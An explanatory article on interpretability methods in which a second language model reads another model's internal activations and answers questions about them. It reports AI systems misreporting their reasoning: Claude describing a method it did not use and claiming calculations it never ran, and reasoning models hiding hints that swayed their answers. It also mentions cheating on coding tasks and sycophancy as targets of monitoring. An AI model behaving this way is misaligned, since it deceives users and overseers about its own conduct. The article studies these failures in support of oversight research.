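# Language models that answer questions about another model's internal activations

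## Activations, and why one would ask a second model about them

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those numbers through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. The field of interpretability studies the intermediate numbers. Since about 2024, some interpretability researchers have tried to read these numbers by copying some of them from one language model into the input of a second, then asking the second model about them in plain English. The model under study is called the *subject model*, and the model that answers is called the *assistant*.

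This section uses one invented example, a chatbot on a travel site. The site's operator puts a short instruction, which customers can't see, before every conversation. When a customer types a question, the model receives the instruction and the question as one text: "Favour the Aurora. Which Porto hotel suits two children?"

### From a prompt to an activation

Software first cuts the text into about a dozen tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up each token in a table that lists a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released for anyone to download, each vector has 4,096 numbers. At this stage the vector for "hotel" is the same in every text.

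The vectors then pass through the layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings information to a token's position from that position and the ones before it. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it finds; each adds its output to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

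$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector at any layer equals the original table entry plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. From here on, *activation* means the residual stream at one layer and one token position, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

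The question mark that ends the example enters the model as just the vector for a question mark. By the middle layers, attention has had many chances to bring in Porto, the children and the operator's sentence, so a single activation at that position may hold traces of the entire prompt, along with whatever the model has worked out from it. Nobody can see this by looking at the activation. A dozen tokens in 32 layers make 384 activations, or about 1.6 million numbers, and the individual numbers have no dependable meaning. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out its coordinate axes, so a concept may lie along any direction in the space rather than along a single coordinate.

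### Why not ask the chatbot?

Suppose the chatbot recommends the Aurora. The customer asks why, and it replies that the Aurora has a pool and family rooms. That may well be true, but it can fail in several ways as an explanation of how the chatbot arrived at its recommendation.

The model may be unable to report why it chose the hotel. Its explanation is more next-token prediction, and ordinary training does little to tie that explanation to the computation that made the choice. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested how well eight freely downloadable models could report on their own processing. Ferrara either altered something inside the model, such as the residual stream at one site, or altered nothing, and then asked the model whether anything had changed. The models' reports scored an AUROC of 0.5007. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores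 higher than an untouched one, so guessing gives 0.5. But the activations did contain information about the change. A simple classifier that read them directly detected it with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, where guessing would give 50%.

This is a single-author preprint on models of at most 15 billion parameters, and the changes were artificial. Its clearest result is also encouraging, since a model fine-tuned (trained further) to report this kind of change did so almost perfectly, even for alterations absent from its training. Larger models may also do better without such training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes, but not consistently, describe themselves accurately after experimenters insert a concept into their activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that the models may detect only that something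 is unusual, because four open-weight models often mistook a different kind of trial for a real insertion. The present evidence is too weak to justify relying on self-report.

A model may also fail to mention what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave twelve open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. It then measured how often the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. They also depend on how the reasoning is classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the private reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers a user would see, a gap too large to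 be explained by the choice of method.

Finally, the model may make up a reason. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model, Claude, added 36 and 59 using two internal paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that determined its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the standard method of carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned a different way to do it. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but researchers could find no trace of it.

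### What the older tools return

Researchers had ways of reading activations long before they thought of asking a second model about them. The relevant difference between the older methods and this one is the form of the output.

A *probe* is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, that a researcher trains on labelled examples to score a property chosen in advance. For example, a researcher could collect prompts with and without hidden instructions, train a probe to tell them apart, and get a score of 0.97 for the hotel prompt. Probes take little compute and can be very good. Barez and colleagues describe one, built from a handful of contrasting sentences, that detected with an AUROC above 99% when a model's hidden harmful behaviour had been triggered. But the researcher has to think of the property first, and each new property needs a new probe. A high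 score also shows only that the information is present in the activation, not that the model goes on to use it.

The *logit lens* turns an activation from a middle layer into a list of single tokens. It applies the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer, as if the computation had stopped early. At the question mark it might return "Aurora", "hotel" and "The", each with a score. The method needs no training. Its output is hard to interpret in early layers, where the vectors are not yet in a format suited to the final matrix. Even a clear result is only a word. "Aurora" at the top of the list could mean that the model has already selected it as its recommendation, or merely that the activation carries the name at that point.

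A *sparse autoencoder* gives a weighted list of learned features. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction for a feature, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's strength in this activation, which is zero for most features. Nobody picks the features beforehand, so the list can include things no one thought to look for. But each entry has the form "feature 8,112 at strength 3.4", and a person or another language model still has to inspect the texts that activate that feature and write a label for it. The sum is also an approximation, and Barez and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence that models don't represent everything as single directions.

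### Activations and a question in, free text out

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) named and defined the alternative in *LatentQA*. A LatentQA system takes an activation and any natural-language question about it, and answers in natural language. It does not need the prompt or the reply. In the hotel example, it might receive the middle-layer activation at the question mark and the question "What is the model about to recommend, and why?"

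The assistant usually starts as a copy of the subject model, on the reasoning that a copy should already be able to make some use of the subject's activations, and is then trained. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants on a wider mixture of questions, using *LoRA adapters*. An adapter leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to them, so removing it restores the original model. For example, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can be the product of a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, in which case training adjusts about 131,000 weights instead of nearly 17 million.

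Two methods from early 2024 needed no training. Both insert an activation into a fixed prompt and let an unmodified model continue the text. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and put the activation in place of the question mark. A model that continues the pattern should then name whatever the activation represents. *Patchscopes* also used a prompt that asked for descriptions of entities, and inserted the activation at the last word of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers. The output referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and only at later layers to Alexander, as the model combined the words of the name.

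*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a plainer prompt, with a slot for the activation followed by a request to repeat or summarise the message in the slot. It can be hard to tell which parts of the output came from the activation and which the model added, a problem the field still faces. If the model produces "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have held the whole statement, or it may have held only "Mount Everest" and the model supplied a likely continuation. *SelfIE* therefore computes how much the probability of each output word drops when the activation is absent from the slot. Words the model would have produced anyway score near zero. Ghandeharioun and colleagues give a related warning about their own method, that the layers after the insertion can add information.

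According to Pan and colleagues, untrained reading is also brittle because vectors from the middle of a model do not resemble the ones it normally receives near its input. Training the assistant is meant to fix this, but it does not address the Everest problem and may well make it worse, because the assistant learns to give full and plausible answers.

### Four things an answer might describe

Suppose the assistant answers, "The model will recommend the Aurora to this family on holiday, because the operator told it to." This answer makes claims of different kinds, and evidence for one may not support another.

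Part of it concerns *the text that the model read*. The prompt did contain an instruction to favour the Aurora, and an assistant can get this right by recovering words from the activation. Anyone who has the prompt can check this part, so it is the least useful to learn unless the prompt is missing. Recovering text also makes other successes hard to judge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an assistant can rebuild the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone, which looks from outside exactly like reading the model's state.

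"This family on holiday" concerns *what the model inferred*, since the prompt mentions two children and a hotel but not a family or a holiday. Models do form such intermediate conclusions. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic found active features for Texas inside it, though the word was not in the question. But the assistant is also a language model and can draw the same inference. Anthropic's post on Activation Oracles describes a subject model that has picked up several facts about a user without ever inferring that the user is Irish. An assistant trained to guess where users come from might combine those clues itself and report an inference that the subject model never made.

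Another question is *what the model will do*, which here is to recommend the Aurora. The activation can hold information that is not yet in any text. In the Claude research, the model had to rhyme with "grab it", and "rabbit" was active before it had written the first word of the new line. One can check a prediction about what the model will do by letting it run. But even a correct prediction may not have come from a plan recorded in the activation, because a reader who knew the prompt could often have guessed it.

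The word "because" introduces a claim about what caused the behaviour, which is the hardest kind to establish. The chatbot could have recommended the Aurora because of the pool, even though the instruction was in the prompt and traces of it were in the activation. Evidence of a cause has to come from changing something. Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate step. For the hotel, one could delete the operator's sentence and run the prompt again. If the chatbot now recommends somewhere else, the instruction mattered. If it still recommends the Aurora, the question remains open, because the instruction and the pool may each have been enough on their own.

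## How an activation is placed in the second model's input

A language model accepts only text as input, so researchers insert the activation while the second model is processing an ordinary prompt. Software changes a few of the vectors in the model's residual stream before the remaining layers run.

### The procedure

The subject model is again the hotel chatbot. Software runs it on "Favour the Aurora. Which Porto hotel suits two children?" and saves vectors from the residual stream at one layer, the *read layer*. The subject doesn't need to write a reply. In this example, the read layer is layer 16, halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, and the researcher keeps only the vectors at "two", "children" and the final question mark, each a list of 4,096 numbers.

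The researcher then writes a prompt for the assistant. In the format that Karvonen and colleagues use, it gives the number of the read layer, then one placeholder for each saved vector, then the question. Their placeholder is an ordinary question mark:

> Layer 16: ? ? ? What is the model about to recommend, and why?

The prompt contains nothing about Porto, children or the Aurora. The assistant looks up each token in its table and starts passing the vectors through its layers, as it would with any text. At an early layer, called the *write layer*, software changes the residual stream only at the three placeholder positions, using one saved vector for each. A position changed this way is called a *soft token*. Unlike an ordinary token, which always starts from a vector in the table, a soft token can carry any list of 4,096 numbers.

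The remaining layers run normally. Attention can carry information from the soft tokens to the words of the question, and later to the words of the answer, just as it can from any earlier words. The placeholders come before the question, so they can't receive information from it, and the assistant processes them the same way whatever the question is. The assistant then generates its answer one token at a time.

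### Replacing a vector or adding to it

At the write layer, each placeholder already has a vector of its own, $h$, and the software has to combine it with the saved activation $v$. Pan and colleagues discard $h$ and put $v$ in its place:

$$h' = v$$

Karvonen and colleagues keep $h$ and add a rescaled copy of $v$:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing $v$ by its length gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction, and multiplying by $\|h\|$ makes it as long as the placeholder's own vector. The method is called norm-matched addition.

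A two-dimensional example shows the difference between replacement and addition. Let $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 20)$. Replacement gives $(0, 20)$. Addition scales $v$ to length 1, giving $(0, 1)$, then multiplies it by the length of $h$ to get $(0, 5)$, so the result is $(3, 9)$. Whatever $v$ is, the sum can't be more than twice as long as $h$.

Karvonen and colleagues switched from replacement to addition after the length of the activations grew during training, 20-fold when they wrote at layer 0 and 100,000-fold when they wrote at layer 1. They also wanted one assistant to accept vectors from very different sources, such as activations from different layers, differences between two models' activations, and the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder. Norm matching brings all of these to the same scale, so they don't need to calibrate each kind.

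Norm matching discards the length of $v$. If $v$ had been $(0, 2)$ instead of $(0, 20)$, the result would still be $(3, 9)$. This probably does no harm for many questions, but it matters for one of the uses that Karvonen and colleagues test. To find out what fine-tuning has changed in a model, they subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and insert the difference. The length of that difference reflects how far the activation has moved. Norm matching gives a difference close to zero the same strength as a large one, so the assistant receives a full-strength direction to describe even when almost nothing has changed.

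Discarding the activation's length and adding the activation to the existing vector are separate choices, and researchers have combined them in other ways. For Claude Haiku 3.5, a small closed model from Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues scaled the activation to a fixed length and replaced the vector at layer 0 with it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes adding the activation at its original length, which in the example would give $(3, 24)$. The activation is taken from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and added at layer 18 of the assistant, where the existing vector should already be of similar length.

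There is little evidence on whether replacing or adding works better. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that on Qwen3-8B, every run that replaced the token's initial vector with a fixed-scale activation did significantly worse than norm-matched addition, but it doesn't formally compare the two. *Oracle Lens*, an unreviewed model card for assistants built on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, instead lists overwriting at layer 1 as its best single-layer recipe, while its other option adds the raw activation at layer 44. Both comparisons also change the layer where the activation is inserted, so neither isolates the effect of adding it.

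How strongly to add is a better-tested question. *Building Better Activation Oracles* puts a factor of 2 in front of the added term:

$$h' = h + 2\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The example now gives $(3, 14)$. Overall performance barely improved, but the score for avoiding invented details rose from 79% to 85%. The paper suggests that language models tend to spread weight fairly evenly over the tokens in a prompt, because a single token rarely determines the entire answer, and that a longer vector helps counteract this tendency. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the factor helped.

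### Where to read and where to write

Pan and colleagues tried various combinations of layers on Llama-3-8B and chose to read activations at layer 15 and write them at layer 0. They reason that the middle layers hold the richest representation of meaning, and that writing as early as possible gives the assistant the most layers to process the activations. The drawback is that middle-layer vectors differ from the assistant's usual input, and they rely on training to handle this mismatch.

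Karvonen and colleagues suspected that a LoRA adapter would handle the mismatch more easily if the activation were written at layer 1 instead of layer 0, because the vectors change so much between those layers. On Llama-3.3-70B, results on three tests were between 1% and 11% lower with layer 0, and training error was about 10% lower with layer 1. On Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, training error did not differ significantly between the two layers, and they didn't run the tests. They chose layer 1 for all their open models but acknowledged that the choice may not matter for some.

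*Building Better Activation Oracles* gives a geometric reason for the same choice. Vectors at layer 0 point in quite different directions from those at later layers, and after layer 0 the directions change only gradually. A mid-layer activation is therefore much less out of place just above layer 0 than at layer 0 itself. If this is right, the gain comes from avoiding layer 0, and moving the write layer further up would help little.

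Karvonen and colleagues trained on activations read from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the subject model, so their prompt states the layer number. A researcher can then ask the same question about activations from several depths. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this by asking an assistant whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use.

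The best single layer to take activations from may lie somewhat past the middle of the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* compared layers of Qwen3-8B and found that layer 22, about 62% of the way through, worked best. Moving there from layer 18 added 0.025 to the score on AObench, the paper's own set of tests, where the original recipe scored 0.244. Inserting activations from five neighbouring layers, 21 to 25, raised the total gain to about 0.05. The improvement was largest on tests that compare a fine-tuned model with its original. But extra layers make the input longer and training slower, and according to the paper, a single layer at about 65% depth captures most of the benefit.

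In August 2026, Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described a method that uses every layer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* applies it to Qwen3.6-27B. The method patches the subject's residual stream at each layer into the same layer of the assistant, at the placeholder positions. Each placeholder therefore carries one vector from each layer, so adding layers doesn't lengthen the prompt. Each vector also enters at a depth where the assistant normally processes vectors of that kind, which leaves much less of a mismatch for training to correct.

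If patching overwrites the activations at the placeholder positions, as it usually does, those positions end up holding nearly what a copy of the subject would have computed by reading the subject's text. The assistant should then find it easy to answer questions about the text, so correct answers are weak evidence that it can read anything else. The assistant built this way reached a mean AUROC of 0.796 on five tests of spotting misbehaviour, such as giving in to a user's opinion or cheating on a coding task. Another model that read only the transcript reached 0.828. The comparison includes no single-layer version, so we can't tell from these figures what the additional layers contributed.

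### One position or many

The researcher also decides how many of the subject's tokens to take activations from. A single activation can contain some information from the whole prompt, as the one at the question mark does in the hotel example, but it may not contain enough to answer a given question.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* measured the effect of supplying more activations on a hard task, in which the assistant had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original Activation Oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20, it matched plain Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. Invented details also decreased roughly linearly with the number of activations. More activations probably help because the information behind such a decision is spread over dozens of tokens.

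Giving the second model more activations doesn't always improve its answers. In one test by Karvonen and colleagues, the first model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second model named the word most often when it received only one activation, taken at the marker that opens the first model's turn, just before its reply. For two other kinds of secret, a hidden instruction and the user's gender, activations from the full sequence worked best.

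A long run of activations also makes it easier for the assistant to reconstruct the subject's text and answer from that text. Many of Karvonen and colleagues' yes-or-no questions can be answered this way when the assistant has the whole sequence, so they used a single activation in two-thirds of those training examples. The setting that gives the most accurate answers can therefore be the one where a correct answer reveals the least about the subject's internal state.

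### Why the assistant is usually a copy of the subject

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that an activation can go directly into the second model because both models use vectors of the same size. If the sizes differed, the activation would first need a learned conversion.

Even if their activations are the same size, two models trained separately are unlikely to represent "hotel" or "child" along the same direction, because a concept may lie along any direction. A copy of the subject model starts with the subject's directions.

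With a LoRA adapter, one set of weights in memory can serve as both models. Karvonen and colleagues switch the adapter off to compute the subject's activations and on again to train the assistant. This way they don't have to store activations for about a million training examples, which would take a prohibitive amount of space.

But without training, even a copy of the subject model does poorly on activations from the middle of the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked questions about six categories of simple fact, such as which currency a country uses. They gave the assistant only the subject model's activations on a text that named the country, and used Llama-3.1-8B as both subject and assistant. The untrained method, *Patchscopes*, scored between 0.21 and 0.73 on average over read layers 1 to 15,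 but only between 0.06 and 0.16 at layer 15. The method of Pan and colleagues, which trains the copy, scored within 0.02 of its average at layer 15 in five of the six categories. In the sixth, it scored 0.30 at layer 15, compared with an average of 0.45.

The two methods' scores aren't comparable, because the trained assistant received an activation for every token and the untrained one received only the last token's activation. The drop within each method is still informative. Vectors from early layers remain close to those a model normally processes near its input, so an untrained copy can get some information from them. Training appears to extend this ability to vectors from the middle layers.

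Several details suggest that the copy has to learn only a modest amount for this, though how much is hard to say. The adapters that Karvonen and colleagues train have rank 64, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix they add about 524,000 adjustable weights, roughly 3% of the matrix's size. The Transluce recipe uses rank 16. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that most of the improvement on its tests came within the first tenth of training. This fits the idea that the copy mainly learns to recognise its own vectors in an unfamiliar place, but it doesn't prove it. A small adapter can also teach a model new habits of answering, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 Karvonen and colleagues trained all the weights.

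### When the models differ

Li and colleagues also trained an assistant that wasn't a copy of Llama, Mistral's Ministral-8B, to read Llama's activations at layer 15. It scored between 0.00 and 0.20 across the six categories. Llama reading its own activations scored 0.30 to 0.83 at layer 15, and 0.41 to 0.84 when averaged over fifteen read layers.

Ministral failed specifically at interpreting Llama's vectors. It had the ability and knowledge for the task, since it scored 0.39 to 0.78 when Li and colleagues trained it to read its own activations, and 0.45 to 0.85 when they gave it the text directly. They also tried the untrained method across the two models, after fitting a linear conversion from one model's vectors to the other's. This scored 0.00 to 0.14, but Llama scored only 0.04 to 0.22 on its own activations with the same layers, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether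 one model can read another's activations.

This result shows that training data made for a copy won't work equally well for every other model of about the same size. It doesn't show that one model can't learn to read another, because the experiment covers only one pair of models, one direction and one choice of layers. Ministral scored 0.00 on currencies, the category in which it did best from text, and a score that extreme could just as well mean that training failed. A longer run, or a learned conversion in front of the trained assistant, might do much better.

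Shared weights also did better in an experiment that inserted no activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, called the observer. The observer reads the conversation itself, using the same weights that produced it. Qwen reached a mean AUROC of 0.907 on the five misbehaviour tests. Two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, were trained on the same examples about Qwen and reached only 0.684 and 0.647.

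Those two models saw text rather than activations, so their low scores show the value of sharing the subject's weights but don't measure how well a model reads vectors from a different model. The paper likens its result to that of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which found that models have a similar advantage when they explain their own computations. The paper also cites work from 2026 in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did not always do so better than other models, so sharing weights doesn't guarantee an advantage.

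The case that matters most in practice falls between an exact copy and an unrelated model, where the subject has been fine-tuned since the assistant learned to read it. Karvonen and colleagues train each assistant only on activations from the original model and then use it, unchanged, on fine-tuned versions. It can still answer questions about them, including some about things they learned only in fine-tuning. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a similar case. Its Activation Oracle had learned from the original Qwen3.6-27B, yet its mean AUROC rose from 0.796 to 0.849 when it read the version that had been through observer training. The retrained model may have become easier to monitor, since the other methods compared with the paper's observer also improved on average, though the observer's own score fell slightly, from 0.907 to 0.899. Even so, moderate fine-tuning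 evidently left enough of the original directions in place for the old assistant to use.

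## How the second model learns to answer questions

To train an assistant, researchers need many examples that each contain some activations, a question and a correct answer. The correct answers are hard to get because nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and write down what they represent. Pan and colleagues compare their method to teaching a language model to answer questions about pictures, but in that case anyone can see that a picture shows a dog and write the answer.

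Researchers base the training answers on text they can observe, such as the text that produced the activations or the text that the subject model writes afterwards. They treat a fact about this text as the correct answer, or *label*, and train the assistant to give it from the activations alone. A label can be accurate about the text and still be wrong about the model's internal state.

### Questions about a hidden instruction

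Pan and colleagues give the subject model an instruction, add an ordinary user message, and later ask the assistant about the instruction. They know what the instruction says because they supplied it.

Suppose the instruction tells the hotel chatbot to talk like a pirate, and the customer asks which Porto hotel suits two children. The chatbot begins its reply with "Arr", and software saves its activations from the conversation. A third language model, OpenAI's o1 in the original dataset, writes a question whose answer follows from the instruction. For example, the question could be "How will the chatbot speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate". The second model receives the activations and the question, but not the text of the instruction.

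Training then raises the probability that the assistant gives to each token of the prepared answer. Write $h$ for the activations, $q$ for the question and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ for the tokens of the answer. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid h, q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

If "Like", "a" and "pirate" are one token each, and the assistant gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30, or about 3.2. Most of it comes from "pirate", the only word that depends on what the activations contain. The training software calculates how each of the assistant's trainable weights affects the loss, then adjusts them slightly to reduce it. If later adjustments raise the probability of "pirate" to 0.9, the loss falls to about 1.0. The subject model doesn't change. Pan and colleagues built 16,732 examples this way.

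The difficulty of an example depends on which activations the assistant gets. If they include those at the instruction's tokens, the assistant can succeed by recognising the word "pirate", so Pan and colleagues withhold those activations in part of the data. In some of these examples, the assistant gets only the activations from the user's message and has to use information about the instruction that attention has carried forward to words about hotels and children. In others, it also gets the activations from the reply, where "Arr" makes the answer fairly obvious.

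The label in such an example always matches the instruction, but it matches the chatbot's behaviour only if the chatbot followed the instruction. The activations supplied may also lack the answer. When the chatbot writes its reply, it can attend directly to the instruction, so it doesn't have to copy every detail of it onto the tokens of the user's message.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* makes a similar criticism. The instructions in this dataset are complicated and the questions about them are specific, so the answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations. Training still penalises the assistant for failing to produce them. When the activations contain nothing relevant, the assistant can reduce the loss only by giving the most common answers to that kind of question, so it learns to guess. The paper also criticises the questions for asking about details of a prompt rather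 than the model's own reasoning.

### Facts that the model has acted on

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies what a model assumes about the person it is talking to. The labels come partly from the subject model's behavior, because the dataset, SynthSys, keeps only conversations in which the model's replies show the assumption.

The dataset is built from 80 categories of fact about a user, such as age group or how often the person exercises, each with between 3 and 20 possible values. For each value, it includes generated instructions that reveal the value directly or indirectly. An instruction that calls the user the mother of two children, for example, reveals that she is a woman. For each category, it also includes generated user messages that a model can't answer well without knowing the fact. In one pair of instruction and message,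 the model is told that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day.

The next step is to check whether the model used the fact. If a user asks what to wear to a friend's wedding and the model suggests a dress, the model has treated the user as a woman, whatever it would say if someone asked it directly. Choi and colleagues call this a *revealed belief*. To measure it, they sample two replies from the subject model. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, then reads each reply and answers a multiple-choice question about which value the reply assumes, with "none of the above" as one of the options. It answers the question ten times for each reply, with the options in a different order each time, because language models can favour certain positions in a list. The revealed belief in a value $a$ is the average probability that it gives to that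 option:

$$p(a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{reply}}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p\big(o_j(a) \mid l_j, \text{reply}\big)\right]$$

Here $l_j$ is the $j$-th version of the question, $o_j(a)$ is the letter next to $a$ in that version, and $m$ is usually 10.

A conversation stays in the dataset only if it passes two tests. The value in the instruction must have the highest probability, and that probability must be more than 0.01 higher than when the model gets the same message with an empty instruction. The second test is needed because models have default assumptions. If a model treats the user as American with probability 0.7 whether or not the instruction mentions the United States, its replies give no evidence that the instruction had any effect.

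The filter kept 78,964 of 399,232 conversations (about one in five) for Llama-3.1-8B and 109,514 of 421,632 (about one in four) for the 70-billion-parameter version. In most conversations, then, the model's instructions contained the fact but its replies didn't clearly show it. Some of these failures are probably weak evidence about the model, because a short reply may have had no occasion to show the fact. Even so, copying the label from the instruction would have attributed the assumption to the model in every one of these cases. The SynthSys label is closer to the model's state because the model has at least behaved as if it held the assumption. The filter has to be run separately for each subject model, since two models may act on different facts.

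Two stronger models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, turn the surviving conversations into training examples. For each conversation, one of them rechecks that the reply shows the fact and writes four questions with answers. This produced about 245,000 mixed-format examples and another 245,000 multiple-choice examples for Llama-3.1-8B. Choi and colleagues take activations only from the user's message, so the assistant can't get the fact directly from the instruction's tokens. They then minimise the same loss as above.

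The filter is fairly loose, because two replies are a small sample of a model's behaviour and a margin of 0.01 excludes little beyond the cases where the instruction made no difference. Passing the filter also doesn't show that the saved activations contain the fact. A reply shows that the model used the fact at some point, but the model may have retrieved it from the instruction while writing, without ever storing it at the tokens where the software saved activations.

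### A million easier examples

SynthSys covers one topic in depth. Karvonen and colleagues wanted an assistant that could answer questions unlike any in its training, so they sought more varied training data. They kept Pan and colleagues' hidden-instruction questions and added two kinds of data that are much easier to produce.

Some of the training questions come from seven existing datasets that sort texts into two classes. For example, the subject model reads a film review, and the assistant gets activations from near the end of the review with the question "Is this sentiment positive?" Other questions ask about the language of a text or whether a statement is true. Because the labels describe the text and the world, training teaches the assistant to answer that a popular myth is false even if the subject model represents it as true, so the answer may be wrong about the model. This probably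 matters little for film reviews, because the subject model's classification will nearly always match the label.

The other kind, called context prediction, needs no labels beyond the text itself, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited. Software picks a run of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens from web text or a conversation and saves the subject's activations there. The assistant must produce the 1 to 20 tokens just before or just after the run. These never overlap with the run, so the assistant can't succeed by naming the words at the positions whose activations it receives. In the hotel example, it might get the activations at "two" and "children" and have to produce "Which Porto hotel suits".

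Predicting earlier tokens from the subject model's activations tests something different from predicting later ones. The subject has already processed the earlier tokens, so its activations may well contain traces of them, and an assistant that produces them has recovered text. The subject hasn't processed the later tokens when it computes the activations, so the activations can hold only its predictions of them. But in web text, the correct answer is what another writer wrote rather than what the subject predicted. An assistant can do reasonably well by working out roughly what the text says so far and continuing it, without learning anything about the subject's predictions.

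*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) measured how well the assistant predicted the next and previous tokens in a subject model's written reasoning. Predictions were scored by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing the right tokens and adding wrong ones. The assistant scored 0.38 on the next tokens and 0.45 on the previous ones, while an ordinary language model that read the corresponding tokens as text scored 0.30 and 0.20. Activations therefore helped much more with previous tokens than with next ones. This is what one would expect if context prediction mainly teaches the assistant to recover text, though the result doesn't isolate the effect of that part of the training.

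The full mixture contains about one million examples. Training Qwen3-8B on it took 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, and training Llama-3.3-70B took 90 hours on the later H200. Karvonen and colleagues also tried having the assistant explain the features of sparse autoencoders, but left this out because the mixed results didn't justify the extra complexity.

To find out whether the variety helped, researchers trained assistants on progressively more of the mixture and tested each one on models fine-tuned to keep a secret or to behave badly in some area. None of the training data resembles these tests. The assistant trained on the full mixture did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Assistants with narrower training also succeeded at some tests, which suggests that even a small set of questions teaches a fairly general skill.

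The ten-out-of-twelve result is weaker evidence than it would be from twelve independent trials, because the same few models account for all twelve combinations. Adding a dataset can also increase the number of examples, so an improvement could come from more training rather than more varied training. Karvonen and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that leave out parts of the data, and concluded that both quantity and diversity contribute.

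### Labels from the model's own writing

In 2026, researchers began taking more of the labels from text the subject model had written. Such text is called *on-policy*, while web pages and other people's conversations are called *off-policy*.

When the assistant is trained to predict the text that comes next, the subject's own reasoning may be better material than web pages. The subject may have already planned what it writes next, and its activations could contain that plan, whereas they never contained the intentions of a web page's writer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested this change on Qwen3-8B by replacing the web text used for context prediction with the model's own chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. The score on AObench, where guessing counts as 0, rose from 0.244 to 0.274. The gain is small, but it can't come from extra training, because every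 run used exactly 50 million tokens of training data.

Replacing the hidden-instruction questions helped more. For the new questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads one of the subject's chains of thought, cuts it in two and writes a question about the second part. It is instructed to write a question that is hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations there. The assistant gets activations from before the cut. For example, suppose the hotel chatbot has listed the facilities of two hotels and is about to rule one out because of its stairs. A good question would be what objection the chatbot raises next, as long as its reasoning so far doesn't reveal the answer.

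This change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest single gain in the paper. Adding the on-policy text and the changes to layers and insertion strength raised it to 0.435. Answers also became less vague, which the paper attributes mostly to the new questions and the additional layers. Not every addition to the training data helped. Assistants trained further on a set of narrow tasks never outperformed simple linear probes.

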